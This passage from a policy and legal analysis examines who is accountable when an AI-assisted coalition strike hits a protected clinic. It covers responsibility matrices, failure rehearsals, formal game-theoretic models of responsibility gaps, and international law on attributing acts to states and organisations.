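Purchasing rules may leave gaps too. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting programme. The programme manager has to follow the department's policy on responsible AI, but the main instruction has no fixed step for verifying, before the execution phase, that the system makes meaningful human oversight technically possible. Row 2 of the matrix could therefore name one accountable director who followed every required step and still accepted a model with no documented limits on its use.

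### The accountability surface

While a matrix starts from decisions, *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024) starts from failures. Holland Michel defines the accountability surface as the degree to which the people involved in using force can be held accountable for undue harm. He would ask whether any new tool, even a simple one, expands or shrinks that surface.

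He adapts the term from cybersecurity, where a system's "attack surface" is how vulnerable it is to hacking. The comparison is slightly awkward, because a small attack surface is good and a small accountability surface is bad. In one passage he describes the surface as a measure of gaps, which would reverse its meaning. But the metaphor makes accountability a matter of degree. An army might discipline the wrong person, or give a soldier only a stern talking-to for a decision that killed several civilians, and neither outcome is simply "accountable" or "not accountable".

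Holland Michel expects automation to shrink the surface. In his example, a faulty detection during analysis causes a target to be given too high a military value during planning. Weapons are then directed at it, and civilians die. He argues that if nobody could have detected the error, it would be unfair to blame the people involved or the engineers who tested the system in good faith. He also doubts that involving humans at more points necessarily helps, since more people can make it harder to work out who is responsible.

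The argument depends on the error being undetectable, but many errors can be detected. In the clinic case, a reviewer could have seen that the record was six years old. Holland Michel also rejects the common reply that automation may reduce harm overall. A military that rarely kills civilians by mistake can still fail to hold anyone accountable when it does.

His method is to list the ways the system might fail and the ways a person might fail when using it, and to ask of each, "With whom would the buck stop?" For the twelve decisions, part of the list might look like this:

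| Failure | Where it would stop |
|---|---|
| The reviewer accepts the clinic without opening the imagery | Reviewer |
| The model mistakes the clinic's aerial for a command post's | Programme director, nation C, if a reasonable test would have shown it |
| The harm assessor rejects a true report for lack of video | Head of harm assessment, who could not have known better |
| An update raises every score by 0.1, so the old threshold admits hundreds more buildings | Nobody |

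The last failure would remain a problem even if the matrix named one person for the update and another for the threshold. The first could correctly say that the update worked as described, and the second that the threshold hadn't changed. Working through a list of failures can reveal gaps between rows that the matrix can't show.

The drawback is the number of combinations. Twelve decisions give 66 possible pairs, and each pair could go wrong in several ways. A staff can examine only the pairs that look dangerous, and may overlook the one that causes a failure. Holland Michel therefore advises having a plan for unexpected failures.

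### Asking operators what they feel responsible for

People named in the matrix may not see their jobs as it describes them. After the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, investigators asked officers from the radar aircraft who was responsible for tracking the helicopters. One said, "I honestly don't know," and Captain Jim Wang, the senior director, said, "No one is responsible," according to *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. Asking them the same question before the flight might have revealed the gap.

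Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, proposes a set of interview questions for this purpose, called Decision Responsibility Probes. They extend the critical decision method, an established way of studying how people decide, in which an interviewer takes someone back through the decision points of an incident. The new questions come under three headings:

- Responsibility: at which points did the person feel responsible, and how did they work out which person or system was responsible?
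- Agency and autonomy: at which points did they feel free to apply their own considerations?
- Capability: at which points did they feel that they had the skills and knowledge to decide?

Under each heading, the interviewer asks exactly when the feeling stopped and why. Existing tests of situational awareness show whether the person knew what was going on. Together, the interview and the tests cover Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility, which are free choice, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act.

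Devitt worries about "cooked apples", her term for good personnel whom a military puts in untenable positions. Some may feel too responsible for something they could hardly have changed, and suffer lasting psychological harm. Others may stop feeling responsible because the software seems to have decided. Filler likewise warns that layers of confidence scores and procedures can act as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that violence was technically authorised rather than their own decision.

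One of Devitt's examples is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. In the account she quotes, the military punished 12 of the 16 people involved, including a general, the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible but never received an answer. Blame did not fall only on the lowest ranks, but Devitt objects that nobody higher up took responsibility for the system of people and technology that had produced the attack.

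The answers are more useful when compared with the matrix. If row 7 names the reviewer but the reviewer says, "I only pass on what the model finds," the headquarters has an accountable person who doesn't accept the role. A pilot who feels responsible for choosing the target may be taking on someone else's responsibility. Feelings don't determine who is accountable, though, and an officer may tell the interviewer what a superior would like to hear.

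### Rehearsing a failure

On 12 September 1994, a week before American troops landed in Haiti to restore its elected president, US Atlantic Command held a planning rehearsal with the civilian agencies involved. It was the first time all the senior military and civilian players had met to discuss the operation. *Interagency and Political-Military Dimensions of Peace Operations*, by Hayes and Wheatley, reports that participants at a workshop the following year said the rehearsal had too many people for real candour and that "people just recited what they were doing." A senior officer reportedly said this was the kind of planning that gets people killed.

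The meeting did show how much coordination was still needed, and a smaller one afterwards resolved much of the confusion. Individual agencies had planned well, but they had no joint operational plan. CSIS, an American think tank, attributes the lack of one to the secrecy around the military's plans. Some gaps remained at the time of the landing. In the city of Cap-Haïtien, the Army and Coast Guard commanders pitched their tents side by side, but for 30 days nobody was there to answer their questions about civilian aid. Aid officials in Washington couldn't arrange transport because their military contacts had left for Haiti.

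The organisers of an exercise for the clinic case could therefore invent a failure and give it to small national teams in separate rooms. The teams might be told, "Last week's update put a clinic on the target list. This morning nation B bombed it. Who must explain the update?" They would have an hour to answer, using their normal telephones and databases, and the organisers would record every answer and every request for a file. The exercise should avoid briefings, in which each organisation can describe its own part and sound well prepared.

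An invented first attempt might go like this:

| Team | Its answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Nation A | Programme director, nation C | 6 minutes |
| Nation B | Could not say | No name in an hour |
| Nation C | Network director, nation A | 9 minutes |
| Headquarters | The company's chief engineer | 15 minutes |

In the matrix, nations A and C both claimed responsibility for the update. Once the update has killed people, each blames the other. An exercise might reveal this reversal, which can't appear in a matrix filled in when nothing has gone wrong.

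The average time to name someone would be misleading here because three teams each quickly named a different person. The organisers should also time how long each named person takes to accept that the question is theirs to answer, which nobody in this exercise did within the hour.

Comparing the teams in pairs gives a simple measure of disagreement. Four teams make six pairs, and here all six disagree, so the score is 100%. If three teams later gave the same name and the fourth gave another, three of the six pairs would still disagree, and the score would be 50%. The measure is deliberately strict because one government's refusal to answer can stop an inquiry.

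The organisers could also record:

- how many of the requested files arrived, and how long they took;
- how long it took to find someone who could switch off the model, and whether that person did so;
- how many of the five questions the accountable person could answer with evidence.

Holding someone to account involves questioning and judging them as well as identifying them. The exercise can cover these steps too if someone plays nation B's parliamentary committee and asks for documents that nation A would prefer not to share. The organisers could also run the exercise at night, or while the programme director is on leave, to check whether a deputy knows the job.

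### Cost, coverage and blind spots

Little has been published on the resources this work requires. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) is the nearest guide. It describes three-hour training sessions for groups of up to seven people, with 90 minutes for the exercise itself. At that length, four teams of seven would need 84 working hours, plus preparation. The other resource figures below are estimates.

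| Method | Main cost | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility matrix | Some days of staff work, and weeks of waiting for other governments | Every listed decision | Unlisted decisions, and failures between rows |
| List of failures | A day or two with people who know the system | Single failures and some combinations | Failures that nobody imagines |
| Responsibility probes | An hour or two for each person | How people understand their own part | Duties that nobody thinks of, and dishonest answers |
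| Failure rehearsal | 84 hours or more, plus preparation | One or two failures in depth | Everything outside the scenario |

The matrix is probably the best place to start, because it has the broadest coverage and suggests what to rehearse. But its usefulness depends on which decisions are chosen as rows. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, says that a matrix should also name the owners of independent audit, incident response and redress for users. The twelve decisions include none of these, nor the decision about how many reviewers to employ.

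Devitt's account of a fatal crash in Arizona shows why a responsibility matrix should include a row for staffing decisions. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg while the lone safety driver was on her phone. A year earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A matrix that listed only driving decisions would have named the driver, but not whoever decided that she should work alone.

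Any of these methods can also turn into paperwork. Prégent and Grinbaum discuss the criticism that ethics checklists encourage people to tick boxes and assume they have complied. In response, they have participants argue about their answers in groups. A coalition could do the same by having nations A and C defend their entries to each other.

In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan proposes embedding a responsibility matrix in each system's metadata and logs so that an investigator could trace a decision years later. He also warns that the points where coalition partners' systems meet may become "legal blind spots". Embedding the matrix would help when people have changed posts, but a copy inside nation C's model would do little to establish what nation A's agency was responsible for unless both governments had agreed to the same version.

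### Evidence that the methods work

Direct evidence from military organisations is scarce. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review of general AI governance tools, recommends research into how useful the responsibility assignment matrix is. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that uses such a matrix to decide where interviewers should ask more questions, including about who takes accountability when something goes wrong. The prototype leaves the levels of responsibility blank because they differ between systems. CDAO's toolkit includes a matrix, but CDAO calls the toolkit a "minimum viable product", an early version that it means to improve. Holland Michel's method comes from a policy brief, and Devitt says her subject needs more research.

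The Haiti operation is the most relevant military example, although it did not involve AI. The rehearsal revealed gaps in coordination early enough for a second meeting to fix some of them, and the workshop recommended interagency war games for future operations. According to *America's Role in Nation-Building*, the experience eventually led to more formal procedures for planning between agencies. But the evidence is mostly participants' recollections, and the operation went well despite the gaps partly because people on the ground improvised, so we can't tell how much the rehearsal contributed.

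Applying the matrix to the Black Hawk shootdown would be weak evidence too, because anyone who draws it now already knows where to look. For a fairer test, researchers could plant faults like the four above in a fictional headquarters' documents and give the same set to several staffs. Some would use a matrix, some would rehearse failures, and the rest would plan as usual. Researchers could then judge whether the methods are worth using by comparing how many faults each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how many hours it spent.

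## Checking an approval procedure with a formal model

A matrix or a rehearsal reveals a gap only if somebody thinks to examine the right decision or failure. But a gap can also come from the structure of a procedure, including who decides in what order, what each person can see, and whose refusal is final. A formal model lets a staff check every way the procedure could end, including those nobody would think to rehearse. The model in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) is simple enough to apply to a small strike procedure by hand.

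### Trees, strategies and two keys

Naumov and Tao draw a procedure as a tree. It starts at a single point, the root, and branches at each decision until it reaches an end point, or leaf. The model has four ingredients:

- Agents are the people or bodies that take part.
- Decision nodes are the points where the tree branches. One agent may choose at a node, or several may choose at the same time.
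- Actions are the things each agent can do at a node. Everyone's actions together determine the next node.
- Outcomes are the results at the leaves. There are only two, Yes and No.

An agent has a winning strategy for an outcome if they can guarantee it from the current node, whatever everyone else does. Naumov and Tao write win_a(o) for the set of nodes from which agent a has a winning strategy for outcome o. To find this set, one works backwards from the leaves:

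1. Put every leaf with outcome o into win_a(o).
2. Add a decision node if agent a has an action there after which every possible next node is already in win_a(o).
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

Agent a is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, a could have guaranteed the opposite. For a leaf that ends in Yes, this means some decision node on its path is in win_a(No). A procedure is gap-free if every leaf has at least one responsible agent.

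The definition rests on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated this principle in 1969 in order to attack it. In his counterexamples, someone willingly does what another person would otherwise have forced them to do. Such a person seems responsible despite having had no alternative, so the definition may miss some people whom most of us would blame.

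Naumov and Tao's main example is the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the President can order a launch. Two officers must then turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer can't turn both.

| How the procedure ends | Who could have guaranteed the opposite |
|---|---|
| The President gives no order | Nobody |
| The President gives the order, but at least one key stays unturned | Nobody |
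| Both officers turn their keys and the missiles launch | The President and each officer |

The President or either officer could have prevented the launch alone, but none of them can guarantee a launch alone. The President needs the officers to act, and each officer needs the other to act. So if an enemy attacked with nuclear weapons and the President failed to order retaliation, nobody would be counterfactually responsible for the lack of it. This responsibility gap results from the safeguard that no single person can launch. A staff that finds such a gap should therefore ask what benefit comes with it before trying to remove it.

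### The gap-free theorem

Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a node if the agent has a winning strategy for each outcome there. They call a procedure an elected dictatorship if every path from the root to a leaf contains such a node, though the dictator can differ between paths. They prove that, if everyone can see all the earlier choices, a procedure is gap-free exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

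The easy half of the proof shows that anyone on the path who could have secured either outcome is responsible for the one that occurred, because they could have secured the opposite.

The other half is a proof by contradiction. It uses the fact that two people can't have winning strategies for opposite outcomes at the same node. If both used their strategies, the procedure would have to end in both Yes and No. Suppose a procedure is gap-free but has a path with no dictator on it.

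1. Somebody is responsible for the outcome of this path, so at some node on it somebody could guarantee something. Take the earliest such node, and suppose that Ann can guarantee Yes there.
2. Ann isn't a dictator, so she can't also guarantee No. Nobody else can either, because she can guarantee Yes.
3. Ann can now play her winning strategy. At each step, at least one possible next node leaves her still unable to guarantee No, so the procedure can reach a Yes without anybody having been able to guarantee No since the node in step 1.
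4. The procedure is gap-free, so somebody must be responsible for this Yes. That person must have been able to guarantee No before the node in step 1.
5. But nobody could guarantee anything before that node, which is a contradiction.

Naumov and Tao illustrate the theorem with a university dean who can decide a question or hand it to a committee of three. The committee votes by secret ballot, and no member can guarantee a result. The dean is still responsible for whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have settled the matter either way. A commander who passes a decision to a board is in the same position if he or she could have made it properly, which depends on what the commander knew.

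### The label and the approver

Naumov and Tao introduce ignorance with a game of drawing straws. Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks without knowing which is which. Bob has a winning strategy, because one of the straws gives the result he wants, but it would be absurd to blame him for not using it. They therefore change the definition so that a person is responsible only if they had a strategy to prevent the outcome and knew what that strategy was. If the person can't tell two nodes apart, the same action has to work at both.

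A strike needs only a slightly larger tree. A site is truly either military or protected. An intelligence agency knows which, and sends the approver a label that reads "military" or "protected". The approver sees only the label and then strikes or declines. The model has no chance events, so an extra agent, whom nobody would blame, determines the truth at the root. There are eight paths, and the approver faces the same problem whichever label arrives:

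| | The site is military | The site is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Right | Wrong |
| Decline | Wrong | Right |

The approver can't tell the two columns apart, and neither action is right in both. The agency knows the truth but can't guarantee the right outcome, since the approver may strike or decline regardless of the label. Nobody is therefore responsible for any of the four wrong endings. An approver who could see the truth would be a dictator at each of these nodes, and there would be no gap.

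When the model accounts for what people don't know, the theorem becomes two separate tests. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no gap if, on every path, somebody at some point knows how to secure each of the two outcomes. They also prove that every gap-free procedure passes a weaker test, which requires that on every path somebody at some point knows how to secure one outcome and has a strategy for securing the other, even if they don't know it. The label procedure fails even the weaker test, because the approver knows how to secure neither outcome.

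This result excuses the approver too easily. Suppose the agency correctly labels the clinic "protected" and the approver bombs it anyway. Under the model, the approver is still not responsible, because a strategy has to work whatever everyone else does, and the agency could have sent that label about a military site. If one removed the false labels from the tree on the grounds that the agency is reliable, every label would be true and the approver would be responsible for every wrong ending. But it would be unfair to apply that tree to an approver whom a false label had misled. Whether the approver is responsible therefore depends partly on how far the person drawing the tree thinks the approver could trust the agency.

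Current imagery closes the gap without any assumption about the agency. If it shows what the site is, the approver knows how to secure either outcome and is responsible for all eight endings. An approver who strikes without looking is still responsible if "open the imagery" is an available action, because opening it and acting on what it shows is a strategy the approver knows about. In this respect the model matches the accountability test's question about whether a person had a fair chance to find out. But if the approver has 90 seconds and the imagery takes ten minutes to load, the action doesn't belong in the tree, and the gap returns.

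### What the agency knew

It seems wrong that the agency escapes responsibility when it knew the truth and sent a false label. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) defines second-order blame, which fits the agency better. A party has second-order blame for an outcome if it knew how another party could have prevented it. The agency knew that the site was a clinic, so it knew that the approver could prevent a wrongful strike by declining.

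Naumov and Tao use the example of Tatiana Tarasoff, whom Prosenjit Poddar murdered in California in 1969. Poddar had told a psychiatrist at his university's clinic that he intended to kill her, and the psychiatrist told the campus police. Her parents could have taken her away on holiday, but they didn't know when the danger would be greatest. The university could estimate this, so by Naumov and Tao's definition it knew how the parents could have saved her.

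The definition has two weaknesses when applied to an intelligence agency. It depends on what the agency knew, not on whether it shared that knowledge, so an agency that sent the correct label and saw the approver ignore it would still have second-order blame. It also requires actual knowledge. If the agency's own record is out of date, as target data apparently was at Minab, the agency doesn't know that the site is protected and so has no second-order blame. In the Tarasoff case in 1976, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises that a patient is a danger to someone, or should have recognised it by the standards of the profession, has a duty to protect the victim. A similar standard for the agency would cover a failure to recheck an old record.

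### When two nations must agree

Now suppose everyone can see what the site is, but nations B and C must both consent to a strike. Nation C decides first. If it refuses, the procedure ends without a strike.

| Site | Nation C | Nation B | Result | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Refuses | Not asked | Wrong | Nobody |
| Military | Consents | Refuses | Wrong | B |
| Military | Consents | Consents | Right | B and C |
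| Protected | Refuses | Not asked | Right | Nobody |
| Protected | Consents | Refuses | Right | B |
| Protected | Consents | Consents | Wrong | B and C |

If nation C refuses a valid target, it could not have guaranteed the right outcome by approving it, because nation B might also have refused. Nation B never had a choice. This leaves a gap that better intelligence wouldn't close, because both nations already knew everything relevant.

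It sounds odd that C isn't responsible for its own refusal. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, studies the same structure in the case of Barry Beach, a prisoner in Montana who petitioned for clemency. The governor could grant it only if a state board recommended it. If the board refused, nobody was counterfactually responsible for keeping him in prison. Shi therefore adds a second kind of responsibility, for "seeing to it". An agent has this if they could guarantee the result from the start, never lost that ability, and took the step that finally ruled out any other result. The board meets all three conditions, and so does nation C once the target is known to be valid. Shi proves that with two agents, the two kinds of responsibility together never leave a responsibility gap.

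With three agents, one that refuses approval can escape responsibility. In Beach's case, the state legislature considered a bill that would have let the governor grant clemency without the board. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused clemency, the board would have had no responsibility of either kind, because at the start it couldn't guarantee that its refusal would count. In the coalition, nation C would also escape responsibility if an allied council had first considered abolishing C's veto and decided to keep it. This seems to be a flaw in the definition, since C would be doing exactly what it did before.

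A different remedy is to ask who is responsible for the gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this second-order responsibility and give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviewed. An assigned reviewer would be responsible for the missing review, but if the chair never assigned one, the chair is responsible for the gap. Nation C is in the chair's position, because its consent would have made B responsible for any wrong outcome. The same reasoning could extend to whoever decided that approvers would work without current imagery. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of n agents acts once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier choices, somebody is always responsible at some level no higher than n.

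This guarantee is less useful when the responsibility is of a high order. A tenth-order responsibility, for the absence of anyone responsible for the absence of anyone responsible, and so on, would be hard to explain to a parliament. A staff can probably make use of only one or two levels.

### Choosing which outcome counts as bad

So far, sparing a military site and bombing a protected one have counted as equally wrong, though many people would say that only the bombing is wrong. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, allow for this view by asking who is responsible only when the result breaks a stated rule, which here would be "no strike on a protected site".

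The change reverses the result for the approver who sees only a label. The approver now knows that the strategy "always refuse" will prevent a wrongful strike whatever the site is, and so becomes responsible for every wrongful strike, even one that followed a false label. So does anyone else with a veto, including both nations and a pilot who can abort. The gap after nation C's refusal also disappears, because a refusal no longer leads to a bad outcome.

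Only the definition of a bad outcome has changed, not the facts. A commander who wants to be cleared and a critic who wants someone held responsible can each propose the definition that suits them. A staff should therefore define the outcome before running the check, and preferably run it with both definitions. The broader definition is useful for finding out who lacked the knowledge to decide well. The narrower one mostly produces a list of people who could have said no. It also doesn't distinguish careful approvers from careless ones, since an approver can be sure of avoiding responsibility only by never approving a strike.

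### Several people responsible at once

In the model, diffusion of responsibility occurs when both nations are responsible for a wrongful strike. Each can point to the other's consent, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao analyze procedures in which agents decide in turn and see all earlier choices. They prove that if such a procedure never leaves two agents responsible, it must be an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one must be able to dictate the result from the start. An approval procedure that gives both nations a real say therefore can't rule out diffusion.

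That theorem covers good endings as well as bad ones. When only bad endings matter, Jiang and Naumov show that the order of decisions can determine how many people are responsible. In their example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume.

| Order of choosing | Who is responsible if the colours don't match |
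|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, and neither man can guarantee a match before she chooses. A headquarters should therefore give the last decision to someone who can still correct the outcome, and that person should see the earlier choices. Changing the order doesn't remove vetoes, though, because two nations that can each block a strike when they decide simultaneously can each still block it when they take turns.

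Diffusion is usually less serious than a gap. If B and C both consented to bombing the clinic, each can still be made to explain its consent at home. The two-key rule is designed to spread responsibility for a launch among three people, because each is an independent safeguard against it.

### How hard the check is

If a staff has drawn the whole tree, a computer can check it quickly. Shi shows that the time needed grows in proportion to the number of nodes. But the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The 12 decisions in the responsibility matrix, with two options each, give 2¹² = 4,096 paths, which a computer can check easily, but 40 such decisions would give about 1.1 trillion.

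A formula can describe a large procedure compactly, for example by stating that a strike happens if the commander approves and neither nation objects. Jiang and Naumov ask how hard it is to check a procedure in this form, with each agent acting once in a fixed order. Their answers use classes of problems that computer scientists define by how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in the question:

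| Question | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Is there never a gap? | For every bad ending, is there somebody with an action that would have worked for every later choice by the others? | Π₃-complete |
| Is there never diffusion? | For every bad ending and every two people, is there some set of later choices that would have defeated one of their strategies? | Π₂-complete |
| Is exactly one person responsible for every bad ending? | A combination of the two, which turns out to simplify | Π₂-complete |

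"Complete" means that the question is as hard as any other in its class. No known method answers such questions quickly for every formula, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Checking for gaps appears to be harder than checking for diffusion, yet checking for both at once is no harder than checking for diffusion alone. Higher-order responsibility makes checking harder. Deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes every gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each additional order adds two alternations.

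These results are for the worst case, and a real approval procedure may be much easier to check. But they imply that a coalition can't rely on software to certify a complicated procedure. It is more practical to model one kind of decision at a time, such as the approval of a single target, and to keep its tree small.

### What the model leaves out

Probability is the most obvious omission. A label that is wrong once in a thousand times gives the approver no more of a guaranteed strategy than one that is wrong half the time. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, replaces the guarantee with a degree of blame. It compares what a person did with each alternative, using the probabilities as the person reasonably saw them before acting. The blame relative to an alternative is

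(reduction in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where N is a number that determines how much costs matter. The larger N is, the less they count. The alternative that gives the highest result sets the person's degree of blame.

Suppose an approver strikes immediately on a "military" label, and 10% of sites with that label are really protected. Checking the imagery first would reduce the risk to 1%. Let N be 60, and let the costs include both the approver's effort and the value of a lost target:

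| Alternative | Reduction in risk | Extra cost | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the imagery first | 0.09 | 12 | 0.09 × 48/60 = 0.072 |
| Refuse | 0.10 | 45 | 0.10 × 15/60 = 0.025 |

The approver's blame is 0.072, for not checking rather than for not refusing, which avoids the problem with "always refuse". An approver who bombed a site labelled "protected" would score far higher, because a wrongful strike would be likely and refusing would have a low cost. But somebody has to choose the costs and N, and a large enough N would make refusing the standard again.

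Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility among several agents. In their example, two driverless vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, one would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6. Even if both had braked, there was a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance of a crash, which leaves 0.88 to divide. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, a method that averages how much each agent adds to the risk over every order in which the agents could be counted. For the vehicle with better brakes:

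½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

The other vehicle's share is 0.24. By the same logic, a nation better able to prevent a wrongful strike would bear a larger share than its partner. Mu and Najib don't present these numbers as measures of moral responsibility, and a forum shouldn't treat them that way.

The model also leaves out duty. A network technician who could have shut down the headquarters' computers had a way to prevent the strike, so a tree that included the technician would assign him or her as much responsibility as the commander. A staff can decide whom to include by using the responsibility matrix, which records whose job each decision was. The tree covers negligence only partly. It can show that an approver failed to open available imagery, but not whether a reasonable officer would have opened it.

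The tree also doesn't include a forum that can demand an explanation, or show whether a record exists. It covers authority well and knowledge fairly well, and it can represent a lack of time by leaving out actions that nobody had time to take. But under Naumov and Tao's definition, an agency in nation A could have second-order blame for the clinic even if nation B's parliament had no right to question it.

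## Deciding in law which state, organisation or person must answer

A court deciding the clinic case would ask whose act the strike was, who knowingly helped, whether any individual committed a crime, and whether it has the power to hear the families' claims. It would not decide the case by asking who had a strategy to prevent the strike. Because the court's questions are separate, a state may owe compensation even if nobody committed a crime, and there may be no court with the power to rule on a state that plainly broke the law.

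### Whose act was it?

A state can act only through people, so international law needs rules of attribution, which determine when someone's conduct counts as the act of a particular state or international organisation. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for states in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), much of which courts treat as a statement of binding custom. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

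Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's own act. Soldiers, ministries and intelligence agencies are all organs, so nation B answers for its pilot and nation A for its agency. A state is responsible even if the organ disobeyed orders, as long as it was acting in an official capacity. *State responsibility*, the Commission's commentary on these rules, gives the Caire case as its leading example. After failing to extort money from a Frenchman, two Mexican officers took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because they had acted under cover of their rank and used means that came with it. Nation B therefore couldn't escape responsibility by proving that its pilot had ignored the rules of engagement.

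Nation B might argue that it had lent the pilot to the coalition. Article 6 transfers responsibility when one state places an organ at another's disposal, but only if the organ acts under the receiving state's exclusive direction and control. An arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for papers that a British consul in Persia lost while temporarily running the French consulate. Coalition troops rarely fit this rule, because their home state keeps full command and often a veto. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), about an Iraqi man shot at a checkpoint under Dutch command. A British officer had operational control of the Dutch troops, but the Court found that the Netherlands had not placed them at Britain's disposal.

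An act can also be attributable to two states, if the organ that carries it out belongs to both or takes joint instructions from both. A targeting cell that nations B and C run together might be such an organ. Under Article 47, an injured state can hold either of them responsible, but it can't recover more than its loss.

The company's engineers are not organs of any state. A firm's conduct becomes a state's act if the law gives the firm governmental powers, as it may for private prison guards, or if the firm acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a demanding test for control in 1986, when it held that abuses by the contra rebels in Nicaragua, whom the United States had heavily subsidised, were not American acts unless the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The war crimes tribunal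 for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control", though it was deciding which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible. On either test, the default threshold that the company's technician left in place would be hard to attribute to nation C, because nobody had told the technician what to enter.

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that attribution depends on human conduct that helped to cause the breach. If an operator has no real capacity to assess an AI system's recommendations, the operator's approval may be too superficial to count, and Boutin would look instead to the officials who chose to adopt and deploy the system. This hardly matters within one state, since the operator and the officials are organs of the same state. In a coalition they might work for different states,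 so attributing the breach through the officials could change which state must answer.

Boutin's argument seems unnecessary in the clinic case. The pilot's release of the bomb was human conduct, however little the pilot knew, and state responsibility does not generally require intent or fault. Boutin herself concludes that AI leaves no gap in state responsibility. Her argument is more useful for identifying additional responsible states than for excusing nation B.

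Attribution doesn't prove a breach, though. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If nation B's officers did so but were misled by a record they had good reason to trust, nation B could argue that it broke no rule. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a state that has bombed a protected building.

### The United Nations, its members, or both

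When troops serve under an international organisation, the organisation may be responsible instead of the state that sent them. Three cases changed how courts decide which is responsible.

In March 2000, children in Mitrovica in Kosovo found unexploded cluster bomblets from NATO's 1999 air campaign. One went off, killing Gadaf Behrami and badly injuring his brother. Their father blamed French troops in KFOR, the NATO-led peacekeeping force, for failing to clear or mark the site. The European Court of Human Rights decided his case, *Behrami*, in 2007 together with that of Ruzhdi Saramati, whom KFOR had detained. The court held that clearing mines was the job of the UN's civil mission. It held that KFOR's detentions were also attributable to the UN, because KFOR used powers delegated by the Security Council, which retained "ultimate authority and control". Both claims failed because the UN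 is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

This was a very broad idea of control. The Security Council could have ended KFOR's mandate, but NATO and its members ran the force from day to day. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations* (2011) use a more practical test. Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ placed at an organisation's disposal counts as the organisation's act if the organisation "exercises effective control over that conduct". The words "that conduct" refer to the particular act, such as one detention or one air strike.

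The Court took a different view in *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011). British forces in Basra had interned Hilal Al-Jedda for more than three years without charge, and Britain argued that the UN was responsible because the Security Council had authorised the multinational force. The Court found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the soldiers. It added that the authorisation did not stop their acts from being attributable to the countries that sent them, which suggested that the UN and a state could both be responsible for the same act.

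In the *Nuhanović* case in 2013, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the same conduct can be attributable to both the UN and a state. In July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers under UN command had sent Hasan Nuhanović's father and brother out of their compound at Srebrenica, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. The Netherlands argued that only the UN could answer for this. The court held that the Netherlands had effective control because its government took part in decisions about the evacuation after the enclave fell. Since the conduct could be attributable to both, the Dutch courts did not have to decide whether the UN also had effective control.

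*Nuhanović* doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning fits the clinic strike. The headquarters commander approved the strike under operational control, and nation B's approval authority consented to it. Each could have stopped it, so if the headquarters belonged to an alliance such as NATO, there is a good argument for attributing the strike to both the alliance and nation B. An ad hoc coalition usually has no legal personality, in which case only its members can be responsible. Under the Commission's 2011 articles, an organisation is also responsible if it gets round its own obligations by authorising its members to do what it may not do itself, and they act because of that authorisation.

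### Who helped?

Nation A's agency supplied a record but did no bombing, so the clearest basis for holding Nation A responsible is Article 16 of the 2001 rules, which covers a state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act. The assisting state must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. A state therefore can't be responsible for helping to break a treaty rule that doesn't bind it, which matters in coalitions whose members have accepted different treaties. The help must contribute significantly to the act, according to *State responsibility*, but need not be essential.

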